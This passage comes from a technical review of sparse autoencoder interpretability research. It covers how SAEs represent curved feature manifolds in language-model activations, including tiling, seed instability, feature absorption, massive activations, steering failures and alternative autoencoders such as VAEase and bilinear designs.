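The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j are linked after controlling for the fields and the other latents.

For just two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ log[ p(both active) · p(neither active) / (p(only i active) · p(only j active)) ].

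Suppose two latents are each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they are active together on 1% of inputs and J is zero. J is about 1.67 if they are active together on 9%, and about −0.63 if they are active together on only 0.1%. With more latents, the model can also correct for indirect links. For example, latents for Monday and for trains might often be active together because both occur in timetables, and a third latent for timetables would account for that. If no latent represents the common cause, a false link can remain.

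The method fits the couplings by predicting each latent's state from all the others. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups latents with large couplings, positive or negative. A final check keeps groups whose codes vary mainly in a few directions.

The signs of the couplings should indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues define a group's signed cohesion, ρ, as the average sign over all its pairs:

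| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k_M | mostly positive | high |
| Shattering | much larger than k_M | mostly negative | strongly negative |
| Dilution | much larger than k_M | mixed | near zero |

The centred circle is again a difficult case for the cohesion score. Its code has four latents, for u, −u, v and −v. The two opposed pairs are never active together, so their signs are negative. The other four pairs have positive signs because each latent is active only when the circle is present. These signs give ρ = 1/3. With a threshold above 1/3, the score would place this code in the dilution regime, even though it has only four latents and reconstructs the circle exactly.

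TopK poses a further technical difficulty. A zero coupling between two latents means that they are independent, given all the others, only if every pattern of active latents is possible. TopK rules out nearly all patterns by making exactly k latents active, so one latent's activity makes every other latent slightly less likely to be active. BatchTopK comes closer to meeting the requirement because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

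On the 48 artificial manifolds, the couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true manifolds when k was between about 8 and 16. Covering four manifolds takes about ten active latents, so compact representation is more plausible in this range than at k = 4. At low k the blocks were weak, and at high k they broke into fragments.

To choose a grouping method for Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with cosine similarity between atoms, the conditional probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation between latent values, and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often that would happen by chance. They used known prompts to pick the top three latents for each of the concepts colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high values within each set of three and low values between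 sets. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

Atoms spanning a subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and atoms for neighbouring regions of a manifold need not point in similar directions, so cosine similarity is unreliable. It is not useless, since Engels and colleagues used it to find circles in two models. Their clusters could grow from any similar pair of atoms in a plane, whereas comparing the top three latents fails if those three happen to be far apart.

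The comparison is also very small, with nine latents forming 36 pairs (nine within a concept and 27 between concepts), and the criterion was whether the pattern of blocks looked clean. It does not show that an Ising model is worth the computation, since the much simpler conditional probability did about as well. Computation matters in practice because an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

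Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 64. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using the known prompts. It also found a group they had not looked for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The method can therefore find new candidates, but this test does not measure how many manifolds it misses or how many of its groups are spurious.

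Even a correct group of latents may not show the curve. For days and colours, projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's three atoms showed the continuous shape more faithfully than decoding the three latents alone or plotting their values. The atoms therefore spanned roughly the right subspace, but the latents' values distorted the shape. Projection avoids this distortion because it doesn't use the encoder.

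Bhalla and colleagues expect clear groups under capture and shattering but not under dilution, where couplings are mixed. They place real SAEs in the dilution regime, where the method is weakest. They call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", mainly because many latents respond to several things. Goodfire also doubts that recovery after training is the most efficient approach.

### Whether the geometry is lost or badly organised

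Critics of SAEs could take these results to show that SAEs miss the geometry. Hindupur and colleagues argue that the assumptions built into an SAE determine which concepts it can detect. In image models, Mencattini and colleagues describe latents that nominally detect an object but are inactive on parts of it, while other latents activate on those parts.

One response is to change the encoder to suit the data, as SpaDE does. But Bhalla and colleagues prove that weighted averages of atoms, which SpaDE uses, do not separate manifolds that are added together. For example, if two circles of radius 1 lie in perpendicular planes, both centred at the origin and always active, the activations lie on the surface formed by their sums. Every atom within ε of that surface is at least 1 − ε away from both circles. Each such atom encodes a combination of positions on the two circles, so covering every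 combination of 12 positions per circle takes 144 atoms. An SAE that adds directions needs only 24, 12 for each circle. In Bhalla and colleagues' Llama experiment, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance.

Bhalla and colleagues answer the broader criticism by arguing that good reconstruction preserves the geometry, so the fault would lie in how the latents organise it. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, later wrote that SAEs "don't lose manifold geometry so much as fragment it". The two sides overlap, since Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana worked on both Hindupur's paper and Bhalla's.

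The reply's mathematical argument holds when reconstruction is accurate on the manifold itself. If every point moves by at most e, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2e. But explaining 85% of the variance across ordinary text is a much weaker condition. A concept that accounts for 1% of the variance could fall entirely within the unexplained 15%. The reply therefore needs evidence that each concept is reconstructed accurately.

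For the concepts that Bhalla and colleagues tested, there is some evidence that SAEs preserve the shape of curved features. The curves reappeared in the SAE reconstructions as more latents were included. Different SAEs had quite different atoms, but their latents' activity matched closely when compared only on inputs from one manifold. This match would be unlikely if most of the SAEs had lost the manifold's shape.

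SAEs are meant to make activations easier to interpret, but their individual latents often fail to do that for curved concepts. Preserving the geometry is not enough to justify using an SAE, because the original activations already preserve it perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues blame many negative findings about SAEs on interpreting each direction separately, but they also acknowledge that the training loss rewards reconstruction without rewarding latents that represent a manifold coherently. The disorganisation therefore comes partly from how SAEs are trained, and better ways of interpreting their latents can correct only some of it.

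## Whether curved features explain known faults of sparse autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues use curved features to explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents, why changing a single latent is often a poor way to steer a model, and why many latents are hard to label. If a concept lies on a curve, an SAE can divide the curve among its latents in many equally good ways, and each latent then stands for only part of the concept. This explanation holds only if training favours such divisions, and there are other explanations that don't involve curves.

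### Why an L1 penalty can reward tiling

Although four atoms are enough to reconstruct a centred circle exactly, an L1 penalty can make it worthwhile to use more. Suppose n atoms of length one are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with an angle of δ = 2π/n between neighbours. A point at angle φ past one atom lies between that atom and the next. The cheapest exact code uses only those two, with values

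sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ.

The L1 cost is the sum of these values, which simplifies to cos(φ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2). It is 1 at each atom and rises to 1/cos(π/n) halfway between two atoms. Averaging over φ from 0 to δ gives

mean L1 cost = tan(π/n)/(π/n).

The atoms' amounts total 1.273 on average for n = 4, 1.055 for n = 8 and 1.006 for n = 24. This total cannot fall below 1, because atoms of length one can't add up to a vector of length one if their amounts total less than 1. Going from four atoms to eight therefore achieves about 80% of the possible reduction, and going from four to 24 achieves about 98%.

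These figures assume an ideal code computed separately for each point, and a trained encoder may not reach them. With four atoms, a ReLU encoder can match the ideal code exactly. With eight, a ReLU latent that equals 1 at its own atom and 0 at the neighbouring atoms is 0.74 halfway to a neighbour, where the ideal value is 0.54, so training has to trade some accuracy for a lower penalty.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Among SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the larger ones tiled the circle more finely, which reduced the total loss slightly. Dozens of latents could tile the circle before the loss levelled off. The ideal code also predicts a small reduction. With a penalty weight of 0.1, which they used for other shapes, the penalty would fall from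 0.127 with four latents to 0.101 with 24.

TopK does not directly reward this kind of tiling. It may do so indirectly when active latents are scarce, because a finely tiled circle needs only one active latent instead of two, which leaves room in the code for another concept.

### Dividing latents among features

A small saving on one circle matters if it uses up latents that could have represented something else. To study this, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had developed in 2024 to explain how neural networks improve with size. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then a sum over features,

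p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N,

where pᵢ is how often feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. An SAE with N latents has to choose the best way to divide them.

If every feature is a fixed direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for each. The best SAE with N latents then represents the N most common features, so doubling the number of latents doubles the number of features it represents. Curved features can change this because the SAE may benefit from using many latents for each one.

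Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A larger α makes rare features rarer relative to common ones. When β is small, extra latents keep reducing the loss, but slowly. With β = 0.05, using ten times as many latents for a feature reduces its loss by only 11%.

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another can't help, so pᵢβnᵢ^−(1+β) must be the same for every feature. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If β is below α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum 1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … is finite. The most common feature therefore keeps a fixed share of the latents, however large the SAE becomes. The SAE stops discovering features at about the point where the next one would receive less than one latent. Setting N·i^−γ equal to 1 shows that the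 number of discovered features grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features. The most common feature takes up about a third of all latents. If β is greater than α, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to N, as it does for fixed directions.

A single curved feature can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which the most common feature was a manifold, all the others were fixed directions, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. With β = 0.05 and about 10⁸ latents on the manifold, adding one more lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 0.05 × (10⁸)^−1.05, while representing feature i lowers it by an amount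 proportional to i^−1.5. The two are equal when i is about 2.9 million, which is consistent with the simulation.

### When a feature's strength also varies

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time to find out which values of β are realistic. On spheres in several dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the origin, the loss could keep falling slowly even with 10,000 latents. They measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions.

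When the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, with both ReLU and JumpReLU. Michaud and colleagues think that the SAE had learned one positive and one negative latent for each axis of the subspace, so more latents did not help. They consider this result the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds take up huge numbers of latents, because features in real models also vary in strength. The weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral, for example, look more like cones.

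The ideal code does not explain this levelling off, because its L1 penalty is proportional to a point's distance from the origin, so finer tiling would reduce the penalty by the same percentage at every distance. The encoder is a more likely cause. If all points are equally far from the origin, a bias can restrict a ReLU latent to a short arc. If distances vary, the same bias makes the latent active on a wide arc for points far from the origin and may keep it inactive for points near it. Without biases, every latent is active on half the circle, and the L1 penalty for exact reconstruction averages at least 1.273 times the point's distance from the origin. Four latents are enough to reach this minimum, and adding more cannot lower it.

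If this explanation is right, the result may not apply to TopK autoencoders. In the version without biases that Hindupur and colleagues analysed, which latents are active depends only on the input's direction, so a latent can cover the same narrow range of angles at every strength. Michaud and colleagues also say they don't know how their result would change for curves that bend through many extra dimensions, as the character-count curve does.

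### Signs of tiling in Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of some of these SAEs by how often they were active, then measured how steeply frequency fell with rank on a log-log plot. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000.

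They infer from these slopes that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. But their model makes frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so these slopes would instead imply an α of −0.26 or −0.43. Since β is positive, it would be greater than α, and manifolds would not take over the SAE. However, latents may not match features one to one. If an SAE split a common feature among 100 latents, each would fire less often than the feature itself, which could make the slope shallower. They also make a second, "highly speculative" estimate, taking α from the rate at which language models improve with size. With a β of 0.05, published rates of 0.07 and 0.34 would mean that an SAE with ten times as many latents finds 9.6 or 6.1 times as many features.

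Tiling should also leave many atoms with very close neighbours. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, atoms had much higher cosine similarity to their nearest neighbours than random directions would, but few latents had extremely similar neighbours. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in an SAE with 262,000 latents and found that all the neighbours were dead, meaning they were never active in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the living latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and then shut down latents that came too close together.

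This test can rule out only very fine tiling. Evenly spaced atoms on a centred circle reach a similarity of 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them, and atoms on a curve that bends through more dimensions can stay further apart. An SAE could therefore use ten or twenty latents for each of many concepts without this showing up in such a plot. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 did have many near-identical neighbours, but these may have been duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

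Michaud and colleagues conclude that they "do not resolve the question" of whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. They do not know the true frequencies of features or the shapes of the manifolds in real models.

### Different latents from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared just 30% of their latents across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

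Curved features could cause sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds to learn different atoms. If an autoencoder fragments a circle into atoms that tile it, rotating the whole set gives another tiling with the same loss. Different seeds can also give different atoms when the autoencoder captures the whole manifold, because many sets of atoms span the same subspace. We therefore can't tell from disagreement between seeds whether an autoencoder has fragmented a manifold or captured it.

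Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own atom. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also tried other types of SAE on the same layer.

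| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable share collapsed, although automated explanations of the latents could still score well. Reappearance across seeds therefore reflects something about trained models that explanation scores don't measure.

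Unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable latents, and more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for their lower frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

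The atoms of unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main directions of one SAE's unstable atoms also described those of other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained from different seeds often learn different axes within a shared region of activation space. This resembles Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, but the region is far larger than any one curve. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the atoms spread over, was 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, whereas the curve for character counts needed about six.

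Their artificial example also has no curved features. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 fixed directions, 80 of them spread through the space and 20 confined to one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions at equal strength. SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out directions almost perfectly under every seed, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Packing many fixed directions into a small flat subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable.

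The matching rule also makes it unlikely that differently rotated tilings of circles explain the unstable latents. If two SAEs each tile the same centred circle with four or more evenly spaced atoms, every atom lies within 45 degrees of one in the other set, however the sets are rotated. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so every latent counts as reappearing. Matches are rarer in more dimensions. If each SAE places opposed pairs of atoms along six perpendicular axes, and the axes are randomly rotated, only about half of the latents have a match. The manifold explanation is therefore more plausible for features that span many dimensions than for simple curves like the circle of weekdays.

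*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) finds that massive activations also cause some of the instability. These are a few extremely large values that language models produce at particular tokens and coordinates. They caused the first principal component to hold 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

One latent whose atom points along this component can reconstruct it, but so can several latents whose atoms point partly along it. Let v be the direction of the component and u a direction perpendicular to it. To reconstruct s·v, an SAE could use the atom v with value s, or the atoms (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, each with value s/√2, so that their u parts cancel. TopK does not favor either solution as long as the code has room for both latents. An L1 penalty favors the single atom, because the penalty is proportional to s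 instead of 1.41s. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents tiles, although these latents jointly reconstruct a straight line rather than cover separate regions of a curve.

Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance as the increase in the model's loss when they set that latent to zero. Tiles made up about 1% of latents but dominated the importance rankings. In five models, only 5 to 11% of the 50 most important latents reappeared under another seed, compared with 47 to 63% of all latents. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Removing the first principal component from the activations before training had a similar effect in every model where important latents had been unusually unstable.

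These interventions are strong evidence that massive activations cause instability among the highest-ranked latents. But massive activations do not explain most of the disagreement between seeds, since the proportion of all latents that reappeared after the correction was still between 44 and 68%. Curved features may account for some of the rest, but flat subspaces and rare features that the training data barely determine may too.

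### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE, a latent from a smaller one often splits into several more specific latents. A curved feature is an obvious reason for this, since a latent for cold weather can split into latents for narrower temperature ranges. But splitting also happens without a curve. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that used one latent for lower-case words starting with L and another for upper-case ones; both latents may be perfectly usable.

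Chanin and colleagues identified a more harmful kind of splitting, called absorption. In another SAE for the same model, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its atom contained some of the direction for "starts with S". When they removed that part of the atom, the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. A researcher who looked only at the examples that activate the "starts with S" latent would not notice the exception.

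Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features, each a fixed direction of length one. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made feature 2 occur only together with feature 1, just as a feature for the word "short" occurs only together with a feature for words that start with S. The SAE learned a latent for feature 1 that switched off whenever feature 2 was present, and a latent for feature 2 whose atom also included feature 1.

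Their proof shows why this reduces the loss. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two directions, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The first latent has encoder vector f₁ − δf₂ and atom f₁, and the second has encoder vector f₂ and atom f₂ + δf₁. On an input f₁ + f₂, the latent values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. In the proof, the second atom can grow longer than one. If all atoms must have length one, the penalty still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

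The same reduction in the L1 penalty leads sparse autoencoders to tile a circle with atoms. When a point lies halfway between two perpendicular atoms, their activations sum to 1.41 times its length. An atom that points straight at it needs an activation equal only to its length. The penalty therefore favors atoms that point where data often lie. Curves provide many such directions, but so does any pair of features that often occur together. Chanin and colleagues also saw weaker absorption when feature 2 occurred with feature 1 only 95% of the time.

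"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's measure requires one absorbing latent to have a much larger effect than any other, so it probably undercounts absorption.

Curvature is therefore not needed to explain absorption. It may still explain some splitting, and the two causes can be distinguished by the patterns they leave. Latents that tile a curve should each be active over a range of values that overlaps the ranges of its neighbours. Absorption instead leaves gaps in a general latent's activity at particular words or subtypes, where a more specific latent is active instead. The latents for decades and final digits of years fit neither pattern neatly.

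### Steering with one latent

Bhalla and colleagues argue that if a latent represents only a patch of a curve, increasing its value pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. The experiments on steering along fitted curves support part of this argument, since straight paths between two values often produced erratic outputs. But those paths ran between averages of real activations, so the experiments did not test what happens when a researcher changes one SAE latent.

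Single latents can also fail for reasons unrelated to curves. With absorption, switching off the latent for "starts with S" has no effect on the word "short", because that latent was already inactive. With massive activations, parts of different latents' contributions cancel, and changing one latent disrupts the cancellation. In the example with atoms (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, setting one latent to zero halves the v part and leaves an unwanted u part of the same size. Delisle and Tan measured both effects in four models. Removing only the part of a top-ranked latent's contribution that lay outside the first principal component caused, on average, 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

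Delisle and Tan also tested whether better selection of latents improves steering. The task was to change a model's preference between "is" and "are" by altering five latents chosen from the 50 most important. An attempt counted as a success only if the preference switched when the sentence's subject changed and stayed the same when only another noun changed. With ordinary rankings, no attempts succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding latents aligned with the first principal component raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma-2-2B, where that component is less dominant, the rate was 64 to 65% with or without the exclusion.

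Poor selection therefore explains some failures, but most attempts in the first three models still failed after the correction. Subject number in English has only two values, so curvature does not obviously explain the remaining failures. The experiment also changed five latents at once, so it tested small groups of latents. To test the manifold explanation directly, researchers could steer with one latent and then with its whole group, for both a curved concept and a two-valued one. If curvature is the main problem, steering with the group should help much more for the curved concept.

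### Error that remains in larger SAEs

Curved features might also explain why SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the SAE error, x − x̂, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map fitted from the activation x to this error predicted 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar linear fit predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

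Wider SAEs had less linearly predictable error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part may be a different kind of error. SAEs they trained on the nonlinear part had higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents. Both parts harmed the language model's predictions in proportion to their size.

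Curved features can contribute to either the linear or the nonlinear part of an SAE's error, as a circle shows. If the SAE has no latents for the circle, the error includes the activation's projection onto the circle's plane. This projection is a linear function of the activation, so a missing circle looks the same as missing fixed directions. If the SAE tiles the circle with 12 atoms and uses the nearest one each time, the error changes direction repeatedly around the circle. This error is almost entirely nonlinear, since a linear map can predict only 2.3% of its variance.

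The error from tiling should shrink as an SAE gets wider, because more latents can cover each circle. Tiling alone therefore can't easily explain the roughly constant nonlinear error in Gemma Scope, unless wider SAEs use their extra latents for other features. Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a search for better codes, which reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so poor selection of latents is also unlikely to be the main cause. Dense noise, which Gao and colleagues suggested as a reason for the error floor, remains a possible cause.

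Massive activations affect how large the error appears. If w₁ is the first principal component's share of the variance, the total fraction of variance unexplained is

w₁ × (fraction unexplained on that component) + (1 − w₁) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere).

SAEs reconstruct the dominant component almost perfectly, so a large w₁ hides errors in the other components. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Such a reconstruction could lose a curved concept entirely without visibly changing the total variance explained.

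Massive activations also use up latents. In three models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on the tokens where they occurred were at least partly aligned with the first component. Training without that component reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models, so most of the error has some other cause. Massive activations can also explain little of what Engels and colleagues found. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the public SAEs they studied, removing the first component from the calculation changes the unexplained fraction by only a few percent.

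## Autoencoders designed for curved structure

An SAE can fragment a curve because its training rewards any sparse combination of fixed directions that reconstructs the activations. Some researchers have built models that assume activations contain low-dimensional parts. Comparing these models with SAEs indirectly tests whether activations contain curved, low-dimensional parts. If they do, a model that assumes such parts should reconstruct them more accurately than an SAE of the same size, use fewer active units, or have units that are easier to interpret.

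### Switching units off with noise

VAEase, the model that Lu and colleagues designed, is a modified variational autoencoder (VAE). For each input, a VAE's encoder gives every hidden unit j a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The decoder receives zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is random noise with variance 1. The loss includes a penalty that pulls every unit towards pure noise. For one unit it equals

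½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1),

which is zero when μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1. A unit that carries precise information needs a small σⱼ. With μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 0.1, for example, the penalty is about 1.8. Training therefore leaves a unit as noise unless its information improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

The decoder then has to ignore the noise. If the decoder is linear and wⱼ is the direction it adds for unit j, the expected squared error is

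‖x − Wμ‖² + σ₁²‖w₁‖² + σ₂²‖w₂‖² + …

The loss divides this error by γ, the VAE's estimate of the variance of its reconstruction errors, and γ approaches zero as reconstruction improves. A unit that is pure noise on some inputs adds ‖wⱼ‖²/γ to the loss on those inputs, and training can remove this term only by shrinking wⱼ to zero. But the decoder uses the same wⱼ for every input, so shrinking it to zero makes the unit useless everywhere. This is why the VAE tested on three four-dimensional subspaces kept 13 units active on all of them.

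A nonlinear decoder could avoid the problem if a few permanently active units indicated which of the others were noise. Lu and colleagues argue that a decoder with enough capacity to do this could also overfit. Earlier work showed that a VAE with a sufficiently flexible decoder can reproduce a finite training set from a single active unit, whatever the shape of the data.

VAEase multiplies each zⱼ by 1 − σⱼ before it reaches the decoder. The noise's contribution to the error is then σⱼ²(1 − σⱼ)²‖wⱼ‖², which is zero when σⱼ is 0 or 1. A unit can therefore be precise on one input and inactive on another while wⱼ stays the same. Giving the decoder σ as a separate input would not work, because the encoder could store the whole activation in σ and leave z unused.

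### What VAEase recovers

Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase can find the dimension of each piece in a union of manifolds. The proof requires each manifold Mᵢ, of dimension rᵢ, to flatten smoothly onto ordinary coordinates and hold a positive share of the data, with no positive share concentrated on a lower-dimensional part of it. At most one manifold may be a single point. The encoder's means and the decoder must stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and the model needs at least r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ hidden units. As γ goes to zero, the reconstruction error at a global minimum of the loss goes to zero, and the number of active units equals rᵢ on almost all of Mᵢ.

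The proof compares how fast the terms of the loss change. When reconstruction is accurate, the loss is approximately

½(d − a) log γ,

where d is the input dimension and a is the average number of active units. Since log γ is a large negative number, a smaller a gives a lower loss. But a cannot fall below the dimension of the data without making the reconstruction error too large.

The condition on width limits what the theorem implies for language models. In the earlier example, with ten of 1,000 circles active at a time, the data formed about 2.6 × 10^23 pieces of ten dimensions each, so the theorem would require more than 10^24 hidden units. The theorem also concerns only the number of active units, so different regions of one manifold may still use different units.

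Real training may not reach a global minimum either. Lu and colleagues show that VAEase has an advantage in one simple case, where the decoder's directions are perpendicular and only their lengths can change. VAEase's loss for a single input then has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, while an SAE's loss can have 2^d minima in d dimensions, or 1,024 in ten dimensions.

On the three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 units, fewer than any of the SAEs. Lu and colleagues also generated four manifolds in 100 dimensions, with 200,000 points on each. All the models had nonlinear decoders and reconstructed the points with very little error, but they used different numbers of active units:

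| Model | 5-dimensional manifolds | 10-dimensional manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 5 and 5 | 11 and 11 |
| VAE | 17 and 21 | 20 and 19 |
| TopK SAE | 10 and 12 | 18 and 19 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 20 and 26 | 39 and 29 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 15 and 28 | 39 and 31 |

These manifolds may have been flat, although Lu and colleagues describe them as nonlinear. To make a manifold of dimension r, they passed r random numbers through a small network with r hidden units and 100 outputs. Unless another nonlinearity followed the output layer, every point was a weighted sum of the same r directions, so the manifold was a flat subspace with unevenly spread points. In that case, the experiment shows that VAEase can adapt to pieces of different dimensions, but it doesn't test whether VAEase can handle curvature.

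Another experiment used 500,000 images of handwritten digits from a generator with 16 random inputs, so the set of images has at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9 dimensions, while two estimators based on diffusion models gave 106 and 170.

Lu and colleagues tested VAEase and a TopK SAE on about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activation vectors from a Pythia language model. VAEase had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active units, compared with 45.1 and 30 for the TopK SAE. VAEase also did better on text embeddings of 200,000 Yelp reviews, with an error of 0.187 and 16.7 active units, compared with 0.217 and 30 for TopK.

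Every model in these two tests had a linear decoder, so VAEase was adding fixed directions, as an SAE does, and these gains cannot come from modeling curved structure. They more likely come from its encoder, which has an extra linear layer for computing σ and can set whether a unit is active separately from how large its value is. The extra layer gives VAEase about 50% more weights than an SAE with the same number of units. A fairer baseline would be an SAE with an extra layer for choosing the active latents.

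The Pythia test also used only 300 hidden units for 512-dimensional activations, so its "SAEs" were narrower than their input. It is unclear whether VAEase would keep its advantage with tens of thousands of units. Lu and colleagues compared the number of active units but did not study how interpretable those units were.

### Quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, changed what each latent measures. An SAE latent computes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, while a bilinear latent multiplies two such sums:

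zᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x).

Instead of reconstructing x, the autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of its coordinates, which form the matrix xxᵀ. In a layer of width 1,024, this matrix has about a million entries. The researchers avoid computing it by writing the squared error as

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

where K contains the inner products between the latents' weight matrices.

Dooms and colleagues developed the design further in 2026 and compared three kinds of latent. An atomic latent is a single squared projection, (w · x)². A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few squared projections, and a general quadratic latent can combine any number of them.

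A quadratic latent's shape is the set of points where it has a particular value. If u and v are perpendicular directions, the equation (u · x)² = 1 describes two parallel flat surfaces. Within the plane of u and v, (u · x)² + (v · x)² = 1 describes a circle, and changing the plus to a minus gives a hyperbola. With three or more directions, the shapes include ellipsoids and hyperboloids. Adding the scores of two SAE latents just gives another linear score, which still has a flat boundary.

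These shapes are less specific than they sound, because a single equation in 1,024 dimensions removes only one dimension. The points that satisfy it usually form a 1,023-dimensional surface. A composite latent is low-dimensional in a different sense, because its value depends on only a few directions.

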